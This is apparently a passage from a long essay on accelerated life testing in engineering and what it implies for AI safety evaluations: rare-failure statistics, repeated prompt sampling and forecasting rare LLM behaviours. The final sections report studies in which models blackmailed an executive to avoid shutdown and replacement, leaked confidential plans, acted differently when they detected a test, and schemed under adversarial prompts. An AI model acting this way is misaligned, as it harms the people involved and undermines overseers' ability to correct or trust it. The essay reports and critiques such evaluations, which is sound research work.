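The first two conditions come from Escobar and Meeker's guidelines and the discussion just before them. Escobar and Meeker also advise choosing accelerating variables that cause failures in real use, which covers part of condition 4. The need to combine stresses is an inference from the backsheets, and conditions 3 and 5 are inferences from the Comet. Condition 6 is built into the statistical models that Escobar and Meeker review, and the disk drives are an example of what goes wrong when it isn't met. Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos list inadequate information on times to failure among the pitfalls of accelerated tests, which supports condition 7. Escobar and Meeker recommend comparisons with field data, but the failed predictions are the main reason for making a field check a condition.

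### A hidden failure mode

Suppose a component will work at 40 °C and engineers test it at 125 °C. It can fail in two ways. At 125 °C, mechanism A (activation energy 1.0 eV) destroys the component after 1,000 hours, while mechanism B (0.3 eV) would take 5,000 hours. Every component in the test fails by A, so the engineers never see B.

For these two temperatures, the Arrhenius relation reduces to

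AF = exp(7.91 × Eₐ)

The acceleration factor is about 2,730 for A and 10.7 for B. From the failures they saw, the engineers would predict a life of 2.73 million hours, or 311 years. But B will make the component fail after about 53,700 hours, or just over 6 years.

| Temperature | Hours to failure by A | Hours to failure by B | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 °C | 1,000 | 5,000 | A |
| 110 °C | 3,130 | 7,040 | A |
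| 80 °C | 41,000 | 15,200 | B |
| 40 °C | 2,730,000 | 53,700 | B |

Adding a second test at 110 °C would not help, because the engineers would again see only A. A line through the two results would give them the right activation energy for A and the same prediction of 311 years. To see B first, they would have to test below about 96 °C, the temperature at which either mechanism takes nearly 14 months to cause a failure.

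The error is dangerous because it overestimates lifetime, and a hidden mechanism of this kind usually causes errors in that direction. B has the lower activation energy, so cooling slows it much less than A, and B becomes the dominant mechanism as the temperature falls.

*Review of Some Important Issues and Resolutions when Lifetime Predictions of Elastomers* (Gillen, Celina and Bernstein, 2014) describes a case from Sandia National Laboratories involving two brands of butyl rubber O-ring, Burke and Parker, which gradually lose their sealing force. Oven tests implied that at 23 °C Burke would take about 150 years to lose half its force and Parker about 63. The researchers then measured how fast the rubber absorbed oxygen. This method detects extremely slow reactions, so they could use it at much lower temperatures than the usual oven tests. Burke's activation energy fell from about 1.05 to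 0.78 electronvolts as the temperature dropped. The new estimates were about 16 years for Burke and 50 for Parker, which reversed the ranking.

Among O-rings that had aged naturally for 16 to 22 years, the Burke seals had lost about 50% of their force and the Parker seals about 10%, give or take 10 percentage points. In the oven tests, the Burke seals had looked better.

Gillen and colleagues also describe a way to look for such a change within the test data. If heat only speeds up the same chemistry, the whole curve of decline at one temperature should match the curve at another once the engineer multiplies the times by a constant. A nitrile rubber passed this check at five temperatures from 64.5 to 125 °C. Of two cable insulations from one manufacturer, tested over similar temperature ranges, one passed and the other showed signs that its chemistry changed with temperature. The check uses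 every measurement rather than one failure time per temperature, but it covers only the temperatures tested, so the hypothetical component would have passed at 110 and 125 °C.

Harsh conditions can also add a failure mode. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of light-emitting diodes (LEDs) at six temperatures and two levels of current, to predict their life at 20 °C and 20 milliamps. An LED counted as failed when its light fell to 60% of the initial level. None had dimmed that much by the end of the test, so the analysts extrapolated each unit's decline to estimate when it would fail. A new failure mode appeared at the harshest setting, 130 °C and 40 milliamps. The engineers at first included those results and got physically impossible estimates of life in normal use. The analysts then left that group out.

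The problem was easy to notice here because the answer was absurd. A new failure mode that shifted the estimate from 20 years to 30 would have been much harder to notice. Analysts also need a physical reason for dropping inconvenient data, or they may discard a real warning, as Union Carbide may have done with its pipe results. In another of Escobar and Meeker's examples, an insulation test, the analysts dropped the data from the highest of five voltages. Their reason was plausible, since insulation engineers thought that heat had built up only at that voltage.

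Failure mechanisms should occur in the same proportions in the test as in service. The international standard reproduced by the Bureau of Indian Standards states that a step-stress test, in which testers raise the stress in stages, should not alter the relative prevalence of failure mechanisms. If corrosion causes 90% of failures in the laboratory and 10% in service, a single acceleration factor for all failures will give misleading predictions.

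### Why a good fit is weak evidence

Escobar and Meeker accept two justifications for the relation between stress and failure. The better one is physical or chemical knowledge of how the accelerating variable affects the failure mechanism, and the other is long experience with similar products. For motor insulation, that experience is so consistent that the statistician Wayne Nelson advised engineers to suspect the data, rather than the Arrhenius relation, when the data don't fit it.

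An accelerated test produces results at high stress, but the prediction concerns low stress. Several curves can fit the test results closely and still diverge at the low stress levels where nobody has measured, so a close fit does not establish that the prediction is valid. Escobar and Meeker warn that test data will generally reveal only the most serious errors in a model, and that there is typically no useful diagnostic information near use conditions.

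One of Escobar and Meeker's examples concerns metal springs. Analysts estimated how many compressions it would take for 10% of the springs to fail. The estimate is 900 million if the logarithm of life falls linearly with the logarithm of the compression distance, but 84 million if it falls linearly with the distance itself. The first model fitted the data better, but the analysts could not rule out the second. The engineers preferred the first because of their experience with similar materials, and could use the second as a cautious basis for design. Escobar and Meeker recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis, in which analysts change an uncertain assumption and see how much the answer changes.

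A more flexible model can make matters worse. In data related to the LED test, analysts added an interaction term, which lets the effect of temperature depend on the current:

log life = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₁x₂

Here x₁ is proportional to 1/temperature, so it rises as the LED gets cooler, and x₂ is the logarithm of the current. The βs are constants estimated from the data. The effect of cooling is β₁ + β₃x₂, which should be positive because cooler LEDs last longer. But if β₃ is positive, this sum shrinks as the current falls and eventually becomes negative, at which point the model predicts that cooling shortens life.

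The extra term improved the fit at the high temperatures and currents in the test. But when the analysts extrapolated to normal use, the model predicted a shorter life than under the test conditions. Escobar and Meeker conclude that simple models with the right shape have generally been more useful than elaborate ones.

The choice of variables can also produce an interaction that the underlying relation doesn't have. If insulation fails according to the voltage per millimetre across it, an analyst who enters voltage and thickness as separate variables will find a strong interaction between them.

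All these problems grow as test conditions move further from conditions of use. Escobar and Meeker quote a 1991 warning by R. A. Evans that acceleration factors of 10 are not unreasonable but that much larger ones tend to be "figments of the imagination and lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic". The hypothetical component's 311-year estimate fits this description. It is correct for mechanism A but irrelevant because the component fails by mechanism B first. Gillen and colleagues show an older extrapolation for a rubber O-ring that reached 55,000 years, and comment that it deserves little confidence.

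The limit of 10 is a rule of thumb, though. A factor of 14 is reasonable for the washing-machine bearing, while a factor of 5 could be too high for a product whose failure mechanism changes just outside the range of use. Evans also argued in 1977 that the lack of any other quick method does not justify relying on an accelerated test.

### The test unit and what happens to it

To predict how long a product will last, engineers should test units from normal production, because prototypes and early batches may differ from them. Even when the test units are typical, Escobar and Meeker expect lifetimes to vary more in the field than in the laboratory, because customers use products in different ways and places. Engineers need to know the sources of that variation to design a representative test.

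The test conditions also have to match those in use, except for the variable that engineers deliberately raise. Matching them is difficult. Electronic Design describes a stack of pneumatic valves that failed only when random vibration at a particular level coincided with air between −20 and −30 °C. The valves worked well at both lower and higher temperatures, so a tester who only kept lowering the temperature could have missed the failure.

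The order in which a test applies stresses can matter as much as which stresses it combines. *Accelerated testing data analysis without a known physical failure model*, an article from the test-equipment company HBK, describes a device in which heat weakens the bond between layers of material and moisture then enters through the gap. A test that applies the moisture before the heat may cause no failures.

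Sometimes the variable used to speed up a test also removes a condition of normal use. Rubber in a hot oven can consume oxygen faster than more can diffuse in, so the surface oxidises while the interior is largely protected. At room temperature the reaction is slow enough for oxygen to spread throughout the rubber. Gillen and colleagues found that when oxidation is uneven, measurements averaged over the whole cross-section, such as tensile strength, are useless for prediction. They avoided the problem by testing disks only 2 millimetres across. Continuous running, as in the battery tests, removes idle time, and Meeker and colleagues list ignoring idle time among their pitfalls.

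Engineers seldom state condition 5, that a unit must not react to being tested, because the products they usually test can't react in this way. A rubber seal, for example, behaves the same whether or not someone is measuring it. An AI model can detect signs that it is in a test, and its behaviour may depend on them, so AI evaluations need to address this condition explicitly.

The other half of the condition, that earlier tests must not have altered the unit, does apply to inert products, as the Comet specimen showed. A step-stress test carries a similar risk, because each unit goes through the lower stresses before the higher ones. Using fresh units at each level avoids this but requires more units.

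### How failures are spread over time

A single acceleration factor cannot apply to every lifetime if stress changes the spread of lifetimes as well as their median. Escobar and Meeker note that in metal fatigue, lifetimes typically vary more at low stress than at high stress.

Suppose the logarithms of the lifetimes follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The time by which 1% of units have failed is then

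t(1%) = median × exp(−2.326σ)

If units have a median life of 10,000 hours in normal use and σ = 0.5, 1% of them fail by about 3,100 hours. If σ is really 1.0 in normal use, 1% fail by about 980 hours, although the median is the same. Engineers who measure a spread of σ = 0.5 at high stress and assume that it stays constant will then overestimate how long the weakest units last.

Estimating any of this requires observed failures, preferably near use conditions. In one test that Escobar and Meeker describe, engineers tested 15 samples of generator insulation at each of five voltage levels for 6,480 hours. The insulation was designed for 120 volts per millimetre. All 15 samples failed at 220 volts per millimetre, but none failed at 170, the level closest to normal use.

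The engineers wanted to know when the first 1% would fail in service. The analysis used a power law, in which life is proportional to voltage raised to a negative power, and estimated the exponent as −9. That gives an acceleration factor of about 23 at 170 volts per millimetre, so the 6,480 hours without failure represent about 17 years of use. With an exponent of −7 they would represent only 8 years, and with −11, 34 years. The data from the group without failures can't be used to determine which exponent is right.

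Putting more units at the milder levels helps because a smaller proportion of them will fail, so Meeker and colleagues consider it a mistake to divide units equally among the levels. Engineers can also measure gradual deterioration, as the LED analysts did. They then need fewer outright failures but must know how much deterioration the product can tolerate.

### A prediction that has held so far: plutonium

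The core of a nuclear weapon, called a pit, is a sphere made mostly of plutonium-239. The United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992, so its laboratories could no longer explode old weapons to see whether they still worked. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *U.S. Weapons Plutonium Aging Gracefully* (2007) describes a $100 million study, begun in 1997, of how long the pits would last.

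Plutonium damages itself as it decays. When a plutonium-239 atom decays, it splits into a uranium atom and a helium nucleus, which fly apart. The uranium atom knocks thousands of neighbouring atoms out of place, though about 90% of them return within 200 nanoseconds. The helium stays in the metal and gathers in tiny bubbles. Scientists feared that after several decades the metal might become brittle or, like some reactor steels, begin to swell as empty spaces formed inside it.

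To speed up aging, the researchers added 7.5% by weight of plutonium-238, which decays nearly 300 times as fast as plutonium-239. Chung, Choi and colleagues (2006), in *Physical Property Changes in Plutonium from Accelerated Aging using Pu-238 Enrichment*, calculated the acceleration factor, which averaged about 17, by dividing the decay activity of the enriched alloy by that of the ordinary one. Physicists know the decay rates very accurately, so this factor has a much firmer basis than one estimated from a few groups of failures. It falls slowly and predictably as the plutonium-238 decays.

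Self-healing was harder to match, since it depends on temperature and does not speed up just because the atoms decay faster. The researchers therefore kept the enriched samples slightly warmer, to bring healing and damage back into proportion. A central question in *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007), a review by JASON, an independent panel of scientists that advises the US government, was whether the artificially aged metal represented naturally aged metal. The panel found similar changes in density and strength, and considered the differences due to the mix of isotopes well accounted for.

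Chung and colleagues followed the enriched alloy for about three and a half years, equivalent to 60 years. Its volume grew quickly at first and then slowly, by 0.15 to 0.17% in total. They compared its density with that of ordinary alloy samples made to the same recipe and up to 21 years old. The density of both alloys fell quickly, then more slowly.

Livermore's researchers also squeezed tiny samples of new, artificially aged and naturally aged plutonium side by side between diamonds and found no significant differences. The naturally aged samples came from pits up to 45 years old. But manufacturers had made the oldest plutonium by somewhat different processes, so the oldest samples directly comparable to current weapons were only about 30 years old.

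The old samples could not rule out swelling that starts later. In other metals, swelling begins only after a delay, so plutonium that had not swelled after 45 years might still do so at 60. By 2007 the oldest enriched samples had reached the equivalent of 80 years with no sign of swelling. Hemley and colleagues added a theoretical reason to expect none, based on how displaced atoms change the volume of this form of plutonium. They still wanted samples aged to the equivalent of a century or more, so that analysts could interpolate between measurements instead of extrapolating beyond them.

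The laboratories concluded that most pits would last at least 85 years, and Hemley and colleagues put the credible minimum above 100 years for most types. These figures depend on the design of the weapon as well as on the metal. The reviewers defined the end of a pit's life as the time when its performance margin M falls to the level of the uncertainty U. If the margin shrinks at a steady, known rate S and the uncertainty stays constant, the lifetime is

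T = (M₀ − U₀)/S

where M₀ and U₀ are the values when the pit is new. Suppose the uncertainty is 1 unit and the margin shrinks by 0.01 units a year. A design that starts with a margin of 3 lasts 200 years, and one that starts with 1.2 lasts only 20, although the plutonium ages identically in both.

The evidence was also weakest here. The researchers had measured plutonium's strength slowly, under ordinary laboratory conditions, whereas a pit implodes at extreme pressure and speed. Hemley and colleagues said it was unclear how relevant those measurements were to nuclear performance. Records of past nuclear tests with pits of various ages showed no harmful effect of ageing, but for older pits the laboratories had to rely on computer simulations.

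By 2012 the enriched samples had reached the equivalent of 150 years without alarming changes. A statement in the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Plutonium Going Strong at 150 Years* cautioned that plutonium ageing is only one of many factors that could limit a pit's life. In 2019 a JASON letter, which the National Nuclear Security Administration sent to Congress (NNSA, 2020), reported that experiments had found changes in both naturally and artificially aged plutonium. It also said the simulation codes might not be valid for aged pits.

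JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) finds that the plutonium in the stockpile appears to be ageing slowly, with gradual changes that do not call its present performance into question. No pit has yet reached the minimum lifetime of 85 years, so that figure remains untested. JASON wants further experiments, including some under conditions closer to those in a weapon, before anyone relies on predictions of later ageing.

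## Can a small test sample predict failures among millions of uses?

Serious failures are rare, so a test of practical size may contain none. This makes it difficult to extrapolate from a few thousand uses to a few million, even though it looks like the easiest of the four extrapolations because the model, its settings and the kind of request stay the same.

Suppose an evaluator draws 3,000 requests at random from the kind a model will receive, and the model handles all of them safely. If the trials are independent and the model fails on a fraction p of such requests, the chance of this clean result is

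(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This comes to 5% when p is just under 0.1%. The test would have caught a model with a higher failure rate at least 95% of the time, so the evaluator can treat 0.1% as an upper bound with 95% confidence. But a model that fails at that rate will fail about 1,000 times in a million uses.

The real failure rate may be much lower, but a clean result can't show how much lower, because models whose failure rates differ a hundredfold would usually all pass.

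| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 3,000 trials | Expected failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 1 |

If a model completes a large number n of trials without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that it will fail no more than once, on average, over some number of uses therefore takes about three times that many failure-free trials. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and deployed models' traffic at billions a day.

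### The limits that software engineers found

Software engineers ran into the same arithmetic with aircraft, where a critical computer might have to meet a failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour flight. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long a test would have to run to show this. Software's faults are there from the start, and it fails when an input happens to trigger one. If a fraction p of inputs do so, and the system receives K inputs an hour for t hours, the chance of at least one failure is

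P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during 10 hours of use, its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. A tester would expect to run one copy for 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see a single failure. This calculation assumes that the failure rate stays constant, which may not be true of an AI agent that works for days.

Running the software faster helps only if it would otherwise be idle. If each test input takes R hours, the expected time until the first failure is approximately

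D = R × K × t / P

A flight-control computer that receives 10 inputs a second and takes a tenth of a second to process each one has no idle time to remove. A system that receives one input a day could in theory complete the equivalent test in 1.3 years, because testers can skip the wait between inputs, as a laboratory does when it runs a washing machine's loads back to back. Butler and Finelli point out that the tester can't choose K, and that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

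Developers can run as many copies of a language model as they have computers for. But a deployment that receives a billion requests a day must handle more than 11,000 a second, so it has little idle time. A test with three times as many requests as a month of use would need about three times that month's computing.

Another hope was to extrapolate from the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers removed faults. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. A straight line through the failure rates on a logarithmic scale implied that 23 repairs would bring the program to the standard of a flight computer, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

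Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why fixing faults improves reliability more and more slowly. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so programmers fix them first, and each later repair removes less of the risk. In a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total test time rose nearly twelvefold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only a long failure-free run afterwards can show that it hasn't. The same must apply when a developer retrains a model to remove a weakness.

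They also doubted that testers could stress software as they do hardware. Software fails on particular combinations of events rather than under too much of some identifiable stress. The stress of a user's environment also had no unit of measurement, and neither does pressure on a language model.

Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their basic message was still valid. They said they had not set a fixed numerical limit, because what testers can show depends on the system and the evidence. Cheaper computers had made far larger tests feasible, but that made other doubts more important, such as whether testers can trust the procedure that marks each answer right or wrong.

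This doubt is serious for language models because another model often grades their responses. A grader that wrongly flags one in a thousand safe responses will raise about 1,000 false alarms in a million responses, which would make a single real failure very hard to find.

### Many samples from few prompts

Repeated sampling is an easy way to enlarge a test, but 100 responses to each of 30 prompts provide much less evidence about the failure rate than single responses to 3,000 different prompts. If a model always behaves the same way on a given prompt, 30 prompts without a failure count as only 30 trials, however often the evaluator repeats them. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 10%, instead of the 0.1% that 3,000 different prompts without a failure would give.

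Accelerated prompt stress testing suggests real models can come close to this extreme. Broadwater used the method on four models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B), none of them among today's strongest. He sampled each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

Whether a response failed in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* depended mostly on the prompt and very little on chance. Four models answered each prompt three times at temperature 0, and about 14.4% of the responses were failures. If every response had the same independent chance of failing, 63% (0.856³) of the prompt-model pairs would have had no failures, but 81.7% had none. Differences between the models explain little of the gap, since giving each model its own failure rate raises the expected figure only to about 65%. The actual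 figure is much closer to the 85.6% expected if each model had either always or never failed on a given prompt.

Broadwater's formulas are consistent with this clustering because they allow each prompt its own failure rate. But the clustering makes the precision of the estimated average failure rate depend mainly on the number of prompts. As a rough estimate, correlation this strong makes 9,000 responses to 90 prompts about as informative as 110 independent responses. The margin of error around a 20% failure rate grows from less than 1 percentage point to 7 or 8. Broadwater's error bars for his temperature comparison account for the clustering because he calculated them by resampling whole prompts.

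Taking more samples per prompt also doesn't, by itself, change the expected average failure rate. Gemma and GPT-OSS scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1 on Broadwater's three-sample test, yet 19.5% and 7.8% of their responses failed in the 100-sample test at the same temperature. His scoring rule gives half a point to a response that fails to refuse clearly, so the larger test corresponds to scores of about 0.88 and 0.92. Something other than the number of samples probably explains most of the gap, perhaps a difference in grading. More samples do lower the expected share of prompts with no failures, because each extra sample is another chance to fail.

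Raising the temperature did not reliably accelerate failures. In a calibration run on Gemma, the failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. The full increase was only 1.4-fold, so nearly all the acceleration came from the extra samples. In the main comparison, three models' rates changed little between temperatures 0 and 0.8, and GPT-OSS's rate fell from about 8% to about 3%.

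An evaluator who assumed that a higher temperature always makes a test harsher would have underestimated how often GPT-OSS fails at temperature 0. At that setting, 6.1% of its responses were gibberish and 1.7% were harmful or failed to refuse clearly. Most of the fall in the failure rate as temperature rose must therefore have come from a drop in gibberish, and the rate of harmful answers could have risen or fallen.

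The comparison between models also depends on what counts as a failure:

| Responses counted as failures at temperature 0 | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.25 |
| Harmful content or no clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Harmful content, no clear refusal, or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma does 2.5 to 11 times worse, depending on the definition. The "no clear refusal" category is especially debatable because Broadwater instructed the grader, another language model, to put a response there if it didn't explicitly refuse a harmful request, even if it gave no harmful instructions.

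Broadwater forecasts failures in use by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. For Gemma, this gives between 5,400 and 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries, depending on the definition of failure. The forecast would apply to ordinary users only if they sent prompts like those in his test, which come from a benchmark of risky requests.

### Right once or right every time

Even on everyday questions, a model with a high average score may not be right every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and each succeeded at least once in every family. When a model had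 to be right every time, across repeated attempts and variants, the average for these five fell to 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the rates of succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

A company that wants to automate a routine task needs to know how often a model will get it right on every try, which a single-try score doesn't show. But the exam can't measure the failure rate in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues deliberately over-represented questions that cause trouble by building each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so someone who uses a model only for text would see a different rate.

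### Forecasting from near misses

If failures depend mostly on the prompt, evaluators can learn something from prompts that haven't yet caused one. A model might give a harmful answer to one request once in 100 tries and to another once in a million, but it would probably refuse both if each were tried only once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, mainly by researchers at the AI developer Anthropic, uses such differences in probability to forecast failures that the test didn't contain, much as the LED analysts extrapolated from dimming. The method also avoids one obstacle that Littlewood and Strigini described. They couldn't assume that a program's behaviour changes smoothly from one input to the next, but a language model's chance of failing on a query is a continuous quantity that evaluators can measure and compare.

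The researchers define a query's elicitation probability, p, as the probability that a sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question. Evaluators can estimate p by sampling many answers to the query and counting how many show the behaviour. For one specific answer, they can calculate the probability by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word, which lets them measure a probability of one in a million without sampling a million answers.

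Next, the evaluators rank the queries by p. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest p is an estimate of the level that one query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest is an estimate for one in 100. They want to forecast the level that only one in 100,000 reaches, but a test of this size probably contains no such query.

To do this, they convert each p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The inner part, −ln p, is 0 when the query always produces the behaviour and grows as p shrinks. The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, so a straight line through the scores cannot predict a probability above 1.

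Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the worst flood in a century, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three types of curve. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, a simple relation holds at high scores between ψ and S, the fraction of queries that score above ψ:

ln S = aψ + b

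The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. The researchers estimate a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test.

One query in n exceeds the score at which S = 1/n. Substituting this gives

−ln n = aψ + b

ψ = −(ln n + b)/a

The paper prints the last line with ln n − b, apparently a slip in the sign, since it doesn't follow from the line before. Converting the score back into a probability gives a power law:

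−ln p = C × n⁻ᵏ

Here k = −1/a and C = exp(b/a). Every tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −ln p by the same fraction.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 1 in 10,000. Then −ln p has shrunk by a third, and it is forecast to shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

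| Riskiest query in | −ln p | p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% | Forecast |

An evaluator who tried each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no failures. Yet the forecast is that a million queries will include one that fails about once in 15 tries.

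The choice of curve matters here as much as it did for the metal springs. If the evaluator had drawn the line through ln p itself, the forecast p would have grown a hundredfold at each step, reaching 1% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 100% for the riskiest in 100,000. Extrapolation also magnifies measurement errors. If p for the riskiest query in 1,000 were 0.005% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for 100,000 would drop from 1.7% to 0.6%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but the researchers acknowledge that their forecasts still depend on which queries are in the test.

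Developers can use the curve to forecast how often the riskiest query will fail, or what share of queries will fail more often than some threshold. They can also estimate the chance of at least one failure when every query gets a single answer. That chance can be high even if each query is very unlikely to fail. A million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing will produce at least one failure 63% of the time.

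### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment used Claude models from 2024 and covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. The researchers split these into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that stood in for deployment. They used the small sets to forecast p, the chance of one specific harmful answer, for the riskiest query in the larger sets.

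The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 log scale, or a factor of 50. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a typical factor of 3,000 or more. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. Larger tests reduced the average error, to a factor of roughly 16 to 29 with 1,000 test queries.

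Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so this one tends to overestimate the risk. In a separate red-teaming experiment, the overestimates grew as the forecast extended further.

Forecasts were much closer in a more realistic experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, although the larger sets had at most 10,000 queries. When no test query succeeded more than half the time but a query in the larger set did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

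The researchers also tried the method on misaligned actions, those that go against the developer's intentions. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business uses to adapt a model. Under each prompt, the model answered multiple-choice questions about whether it would seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the misaligned option were off by a factor of only 1.15 on average. The error rose to about 1.5 when no test prompt had pushed that probability above half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The researchers caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect how it handles more open-ended requests.

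### What ten high scores can miss

In all these experiments, the test and "deployment" queries came from the same source, and the deployment sets were at most about 1,000 times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six factors of ten, twice as many as the experiments covered, though the researchers argue that forecasting for billions of queries is only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. For some gas pipe, the line bent within one factor of ten beyond the tests.

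A rare type of query could also bend this line. Suppose one query in 100,000 is a harmful request disguised in a way that works half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing no such request, in which case the ten highest scores would all come from ordinary queries. With the numbers in the worked example, the forecast for the riskiest query in 100,000 would be 1.7%, but the true figure would be about 50%. Drawing more answers to the same 1,000 queries wouldn't reveal the problem, just as a second oven test at 110 °C didn't reveal the component's other failure mechanism.

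The method also requires test queries to come from the same distribution as the queries the model receives in deployment. The researchers suggest that developers build their tests from past usage or run a small trial with real users. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may use new abilities for new purposes, but they didn't test how accurate the forecasts remain after such changes. They also didn't compare any forecast with failures after a release.

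They propose that developers keep measuring during deployment, tracking the highest elicitation probability so far and refitting the line as new queries arrive. Each forecast would then only need to cover the next period of use, and it would be based on what users were actually asking.

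## Does behaviour under artificial pressure predict behaviour in ordinary use?

Forecasting from near misses requires test queries like those users send, but many safety tests deliberately depart from ordinary use. Evaluators write a scenario in which a model faces a threat, a deadline, conflicting goals or an easy way to cheat, and then see whether it misbehaves.

A stress-test scenario usually changes several things at once, whereas an engineer who tests a component in an oven raises only the temperature. A threat of replacement gives the model a reason to misbehave, and a missing safeguard gives it the opportunity. To predict behaviour in milder conditions, an evaluator would have to rank scenarios by severity and know how misbehaviour changes as severity falls. The same process would also have to cause the misbehaviour in both severe and mild conditions.

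### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known test is Anthropic's 2025 agentic misalignment study, by Lynch and colleagues. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, describes its main scenario, in which the model finds evidence that someone at a company is having an affair and documents showing that the company will soon shut the model down and replace it. In some versions, the model also has an assigned goal, such as serving American interests, that its replacement won't share. According to LawAI, models from five companies chose blackmail in 79% to 96% of runs.

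LawAI describes another scenario in which nobody threatened the model. Its employer had changed direction in a way that conflicted with the model's assigned goal, and an apparent competitor asked it for confidential plans. Some models leaked them, so a threat of replacement isn't necessary for this kind of misbehaviour. Willison calls a third scenario "particularly contrived". It tests whether a model would cause the death of an executive trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen.

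The researchers built these situations to leave the model little choice. *Good Models, Bad Choices*, a news summary of the study, says the models had to either abandon their mission or misbehave. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) reports that the researchers concede this in their supplementary material. The blackmail story ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model.

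Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, conclude that the study shows models can produce such behaviour but gives little evidence of how common it would be in the real world. Nobody knows whether the models would have done the same in a less contrived story. They also question what caused the behaviour. A model told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better may waver between the two. In their view, many alarming results have this structure, with a more sinister cover story. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real incidents, also criticises such experiments for not closely resembling real settings, but concludes that they still point to concerning behaviour.

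In engineering terms, blackmail is a failure mode that could have more than one mechanism. A model might blackmail someone because it pursues its goal by any available means, or because the test scenario resembles stories in which an AI resorts to blackmail. Ordinary office work could quite often create the conditions for the first mechanism, but it would rarely resemble such a story.

Anthropic's researchers have replied that they were searching for failures, and that they had trained their models not to blackmail anyone even in an implausible situation. The forum essay *contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* adds that a language model predicts what an assistant character would do under a given framing. Evaluators therefore have to try many framings to learn which ones produce dangerous behaviour and how easily.

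This is a good defence of the study as a qualitative test, like HALT, but the criticism applies to anyone who reads 79% or 96% as a forecast.

A later paper, *Understanding when and why agents scheme* by Hopman, Elstner and colleagues, compared realistic and adversarial conditions more directly. It tested agents for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the people in charge don't want, in four realistic settings where scheming could help an agent preserve itself or gain resources. Elstner reports that the agents almost never schemed. The one exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which schemed 3% of the time in one setting. Passages added to the prompt to encourage agency and pursuit of goals could raise the rate to high levels, but passages taken from real products rarely did. So agents can scheme often under an adversarial prompt and almost never without it.

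### Twelve levels of pressure

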